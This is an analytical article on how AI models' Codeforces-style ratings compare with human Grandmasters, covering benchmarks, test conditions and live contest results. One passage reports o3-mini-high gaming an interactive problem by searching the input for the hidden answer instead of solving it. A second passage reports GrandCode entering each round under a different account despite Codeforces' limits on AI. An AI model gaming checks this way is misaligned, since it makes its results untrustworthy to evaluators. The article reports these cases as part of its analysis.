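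Leaving out the easy problems could also have raised the rating. Under the formula, a model rated 2,512 should solve a problem rated 1,500 about 99.7% of the time, so solving easy problems can barely raise its rating, but a careless mistake on one lowers the rating as much as failing a hard problem. In the 150-problem example used for LiveCodeBench Pro, each extra failure lowers the rating by about ten points. Google DeepMind doesn't give its formula, so all of this assumes that its calculation resembles the one for LiveCodeBench Pro.

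DeepSeek's 2,708 is harder to reconcile with the others. It is 196 points above Google's Codeforces figure and 269 above the LiveCodeBench Pro figure. DeepSeek seems to have run the test itself, since it reports the length of Gemini 3 Pro's output (about 22,000 tokens, compared with 77,000 for Speciale).

No fixed correction would convert DeepSeek's ratings into LiveCodeBench Pro ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a rating of 1,480 in DeepSeek's table and 1,418 in Google's launch table, a difference of only 62 points. It is safest to compare the 2,708 with the other ratings in DeepSeek's table, such as GPT-5's 2,537.

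### How much the test conditions matter

OpenAI's o4-mini shows how far apart two correct ratings for one model can be:

| Reasoning setting | Attempts | Tools | Evaluator | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | One | None | Zheng and colleagues | 1,793 |
| High | One | None | Zheng and colleagues | 2,116 |
| Medium | Ten | None | Zheng and colleagues | 2,334 |
| Apparently high | Several | Terminal | OpenAI | 2,719 |

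The ratings span 926 points, about twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With one attempt and no tools, moving from the medium to the high setting adds 323 points.

Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 2,334 and 2,719 to the terminal, but the reasoning setting could account for part of it. They say in their introduction that o4-mini-high can reportedly exceed 2,700 with tools, so OpenAI's figure may not be for the medium setting.

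Nvidia's results also suggest that tools matter less, at least for a small model. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that its model solved 27.6% of medium LiveCodeBench Pro problems from April to June 2025 without tools and 36.8% with them. If the problems' ratings are spread evenly across that tier, the improvement amounts to roughly 100 rating points. On LiveCodeBench, tools raised the same model's score only from 87.2% to 88.4%.

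### The figures and their sources

| Figure | Model | Test | Evaluator or publisher | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,439 | Gemini 3 Pro | LiveCodeBench Pro | Google DeepMind | Correct; attempts and tools not stated in the table |
| 2,887 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | LiveCodeBench Pro | Google DeepMind | Correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong for Gemini 3 Pro |
| 91.7% | Gemini 3 Pro | LiveCodeBench | Artificial Analysis | Correct; the ranking is frozen |
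| 90.7% | Gemini 3 Pro | LiveCodeBench, August 2024 to April 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Close to the 91.7% |
| 86.41% | Gemini 3 Pro | LiveCodeBench | Vals AI | Not comparable with the 91.7% |
| 2,512 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google's Codeforces test | Google, as reported by The Decoder | Probably correct; absent from Google's announcement |
| 3,455 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google's Codeforces test | Google | Correct, but not a Gemini 3 Pro score |
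| 2,708 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek's Codeforces test | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Comparable only with ratings from the same test |

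## Does a rating of 2,439 put the model level with a human Grandmaster?

The rating puts Gemini 3 Pro level with a human Grandmaster only in a limited sense. The model solves contest problems about as often as the rating formula predicts for someone just above the Grandmaster threshold. But people earn the title by placing well in timed rounds, and the model's rating isn't based on placings. Differences in test conditions could also erase its 39-point margin over the threshold.

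### The case for yes

Problem ratings come from the results of human contestants, and Zheng and colleagues describe their model ratings as "directly comparable" with human contestants' ratings. If so, 2,439 is a low Grandmaster rating.

More detailed results for Gemini 3 Pro support the number. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists its pass rates on LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the first half of 2025:

| Tier | First quarter | Second quarter |
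|---|---|---|
| Easy (up to 2,000) | 94.4% (84 of 89) | 94.8% (92 of 97) |
| Medium (2,000 to 3,000) | 70.0% (42 of 60) | 45.6% (26 of 57) |
| Hard (above 3,000) | 5.9% (1 of 17) | 7.7% (1 of 13) |

(The counts are a reconstruction from the percentages. They add up to the paper's totals of 166 and 167 problems, which suggests one attempt per problem, since averages over several attempts would usually fall between whole numbers.)

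If the ratings of the medium problems are spread evenly across the tier, a contestant rated 2,439 should solve about 45% of them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 45.6% in the second quarter, which fits the earlier guess that the 2,439 rating is based on problems from April to June 2025.

The first-quarter result would correspond to a rating of about 2,700. The model's training data may have included some of those problems, but that can't fully explain the higher rating. The later problems were probably harder for models in general, since GPT-5.2 fell from 75.0% to 59.6% on medium problems between the two quarters, and o4-mini fell from 51.7% to 29.8%.

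*Nemotron-Cascade 2* lists a Codeforces rating of 2,440 for Gemini 3 Pro. The paper uses developers' official figures where they exist, so this may be Google's own number, rounded, rather than independent confirmation.

### The clock

Some developers rate a model by inserting it into the standings of old contests as if it had answered instantly. Zheng and colleagues say this assumption gives the model a "free boost" of 200 to 300 points. Their own method ignores time, which they call "speed neutrality".

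Nvidia's simulated rounds in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* follow the practice critics object to, because they deduct no points for the time the model takes. Nvidia's small model often receives the full 500 points for a 500-point problem, which a human could get only by solving it in the first moments of the round. Where the model gets 493.75 instead, the missing 6.25 points equal one 50-point penalty for a wrong submission, averaged over eight attempts.

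LiveCodeBench Pro avoids this boost, but its problem ratings still reflect the time pressure on human contestants. The ratings depend on how often people solved each problem during the contest, when they had other problems to solve too and sometimes ran out of time. A model gets each problem separately, with no shared time limit.

Suppose unlimited time let people solve problems as if their ratings were 100 points higher. Gemini 3 Pro would then be level with an untimed human whose contest rating is 2,339, an International Master. The 100 points are only an illustration, but any effect larger than 39 points would put the model below the Grandmaster threshold of 2,400.

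Other conditions favor the humans. They can compile their programs, run the sample inputs and resubmit after a wrong answer. A problem solved on the third try still counts as solved, so the problem ratings already reflect those extra attempts. Gemini 3 Pro probably had one attempt and no tools.

Speed could also help a model in a real round, because Codeforces rewards early solutions. A model that takes an hour to answer couldn't realistically gain the 200 to 300 points, but one that finishes in minutes would gain at least some of them. So it's unclear whether 2,439 overestimates or underestimates how well Gemini 3 Pro would do in live contests.

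### Uneven results in June 2025

When Zheng and colleagues published their benchmark in June 2025, they concluded that models were still well short of human Grandmasters. None of the 20 models in their main results solved a hard problem, and the best, o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium problems. At its medium setting, o4-mini solved no hard problems even with ten attempts at each.

The models' abilities also varied much more by topic than human contestants' did. o4-mini-high was above Grandmaster level only in combinatorics, dynamic programming and segment trees, where standard techniques and step-by-step derivation help a lot. On interactive problems, in which a program exchanges queries and answers with the judge, its rating was about 1,500.

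Most models rated below 1,500 on game theory, greedy algorithms and constructive problems (which ask for an object that meets given conditions). These problems often depend on a single observation. In one two-player coloring game, the solver has to notice that a table of values eventually repeats every 34 entries. The program then takes fewer than twenty lines.

Grandmasters compete for rating points in Division 1 and combined rounds, so results by division are especially relevant to the Grandmaster question. All ten models in the comparison had lower ratings in Division 1 than in Division 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating fell from 1,834 in Division 3 to 1,402 in Division 1, while o4-mini-high's fell only from 2,091 to 2,040. DeepSeek R1 did better in Division 1 than in Division 2, though still worse than in Division 3.

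To find out why models fail, Olympiad medalists compared 125 failed submissions from o3-mini with 125 from people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, and 25 fewer in implementing them. Its programs also failed the problem's sample inputs 45 more times, but this difference reflects test conditions more than reasoning, because o3-mini couldn't run its code before submitting it.

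On one interactive problem, the related model o3-mini-high wrote a program that didn't really try to solve it. The program looked for the hidden answer in the input, where the answer would appear only in the mode for testing hacks, and printed a trivial guess if it didn't find one.

### Does Gemini 3 Pro show the same pattern?

The zeros in the hard tier are out of date. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of the 30 hard problems from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5.2 solved four. The rating formula gives a human rated 2,439 only a 4% chance of solving a problem rated 3,000, and less on anything harder, so it predicts that such a person would solve fewer than two of the 30. A poor record on hard problems is therefore compatible with being a Grandmaster near the bottom of the band.

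The easy tier is more of a problem for the comparison. Gemini 3 Pro missed ten of 186 easy problems across the two quarters. If those problems' ratings are spread evenly from 800 to 2,000, a human rated 2,439 should miss about two. The gap would shrink if most of the problems were near 2,000, where a human with that rating would be expected to fail 7% of the time. Still, the results are weak evidence that Gemini 3 Pro is less dependable than a human Grandmaster on routine problems and slightly better on very hard ones, differences that a single rating averages together.

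Neither Google nor Nvidia breaks down Gemini 3 Pro's results by topic or division, so there is no direct test of whether it shares the other weaknesses. Some of them persisted in March 2026, when *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reported that Nvidia's small model still struggled with constructive problems, interactive problems, and problems that require forming a hypothesis.

The same model's simulated results varied widely between rounds. Nvidia estimated that it would have placed 4th of 11,206 in one round open to all divisions, for a rating of 3,830, and 1,727th of 16,234 in another, for a rating of 1,898. Human contestants' results vary too, which is one reason Codeforces moves their ratings only partway toward each round's result.

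### Gemini 3 Pro as part of a winning system

Gemini 3 Pro helped win a live contest against people, though not on its own. Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, entered a system named ALE-Agent in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 on 14 December 2025, and it finished ahead of 804 human participants. During the four-hour contest, ALE-Agent called Gemini 3 Pro Preview 2,119 times and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,654 times, at a total cost of about $1,300.

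A heuristic contest also differs from a Codeforces round in that contestants try to get the highest score they can on a single optimization problem, in this case a production plan for machines that build other machines. They can improve their solutions steadily by trial and error. ALE-Agent did this by generating many programs in parallel and using lessons from the results to write the next batch.

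Sakana AI doesn't separate the two models' contributions from each other or from that of the surrounding system. It suggests that the number of calls, built-in domain knowledge and the mechanism for learning from earlier attempts all mattered. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, was impressed by the winning method but thought people were still better at constructing a plan step by step. He credited the win to the sheer number of trials combined with the models' reasoning.

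This was ALE-Agent's first win after several high placings. Its overall rating in AtCoder's heuristic contests was 2,592, which ranked it 66th among active users, but that scale is separate from the Codeforces one.

Other experiments give a better idea of what a surrounding system can add. *Solvita* (2026) tests three models both alone and inside an agent system, and estimates their ratings by inserting them into the standings of 12 Codeforces rounds. The models' estimated ratings were 2,700 to 2,850 alone, and all three passed 3,000 with the system.

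The difference between the ratings with and without the agent system is more trustworthy than either rating, because training on the solutions would probably raise both. The *Solvita* rounds, numbered 952 to 963, must date from before 2025, since Nvidia's list of 2025 contests starts at about round 996. A recent model could therefore have been trained on their solutions, although *Solvita* describes the rounds as later than the models' training data.

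*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a similar effect for a small Nvidia model on the 2025 problems of the IOI, the olympiad for school students. Specialized training raised the model's score from 130 to 291 points out of 600. Repeatedly generating, testing and correcting solutions then raised it to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

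### The strongest results against people

Google's best-known contest result from 2025 came from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at that year's ICPC World Finals, the collegiate championship. An OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the same contest.

In 2026, AI systems began to beat the best human contestants. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *GrandCode* that their system placed first in three live Codeforces rounds in March. The system, built on the Chinese model Qwen 3.5, proposes conjectures about a problem, checks them on small cases and generates tests meant to break its own programs. In one two-hour round, it finished all the problems in 51 minutes.

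Two of the three rounds were for Division 2, where contestants rated above about 2,100 can't compete for rating points. In Nvidia's simulations, even first place in a Division 2 round usually gives an estimated rating of only about 2,200. The win in the combined round of 28 March is therefore the strongest evidence.

The team submitted solutions separately as they became ready, then entered the complete set from one account near the end. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting score may omit penalties for wrong submissions, but they consider the effect small because no problem took more than four attempts.

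The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July were a cleaner test, because the organizers had invited OpenAI to an exhibition match. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system, which had no internet access, solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI also won the heuristic division, and that there were two algorithm problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

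A month later, an Nvidia system scored 535.4 out of 600 at IOI 2026. Ginsburg says it worked during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the human contestants. The top human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, which Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms.

These results show that AI can outperform elite human contestants, but not that Gemini 3 Pro performs at a Grandmaster's level. The systems used other models, and the field was moving quickly. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, told viewers of the AtCoder finals that the company couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier. That would have been January 2026, two months after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

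### Better than all but seven humans?

Li and colleagues describe Google's rating of 3,455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think as equivalent to eighth place on Codeforces, which would make the system better than all but seven humans.

Google DeepMind calculated Deep Think's rating itself, using 222 past problems. The model didn't compete against those people, so eighth place is where its estimated rating would fall in a list of contest ratings. The objection about time also applies here, because the people at the top of that list earned their ratings by solving very hard problems quickly over many rounds.

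Deep Think's exact rank is also uncertain. A contestant rated 3,455 should solve a problem rated 2,500 about 99.6% of the time, so only the hardest problems are much use for measuring Deep Think's level. Just 30 of the 333 LiveCodeBench Pro problems from the first half of 2025 were rated above 3,000. If Google's set had 25 such problems, and each provided a typical amount of information, the standard error of the rating would be somewhat under 80 points. An error of that size could easily move Deep Think several places.

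"Humans" is too broad as well, because the list includes only people who compete on Codeforces. It would be more careful to say that Deep Think's estimated rating was higher than the actual ratings of all but seven contestants. The claim has little bearing on Gemini 3 Pro, whose rating of 2,439 would rank below several hundred people.

### AI and the human ratings

Gemini 3 Pro can't earn the Grandmaster title simply by entering Codeforces contests. MikeMirzayanov, the site's founder, has restricted the use of AI systems, including Gemini, to solve contest problems. Li and colleagues note that the site may remove accounts it suspects of using AI and scrutinizes high-ranking accounts more closely. GrandCode still competed, using a different account name in each round.

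Many Codeforces users are more worried about people who secretly use such systems. One commenter on a blog post by DNR guesses that over a fifth of the top 100 in Division 1 rounds are cheaters. The commenter says a common pattern is for an account to place in the hundreds or thousands in easier rounds and then suddenly finish in the top 50 of Division 1. The guess comes from looking at accounts, not from counting proven cases.

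The post *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants* complains that sudden solutions to a late problem pushed honest contestants down the standings and lowered their ratings. It calls for stricter checks and more interactive and constructive problems, two of the types on which models did badly in June 2025.

Cheating could also lower models' estimated ratings. When low-rated contestants submit AI-written solutions to a hard problem, the problem appears easier than it was for people, and its difficulty rating drops. A model that later solves it in a benchmark gets less credit. The effect on Gemini 3 Pro's 2,439 may be small if the problems date from spring 2025, but cheating would make later ratings harder to compare with those of unaided humans.
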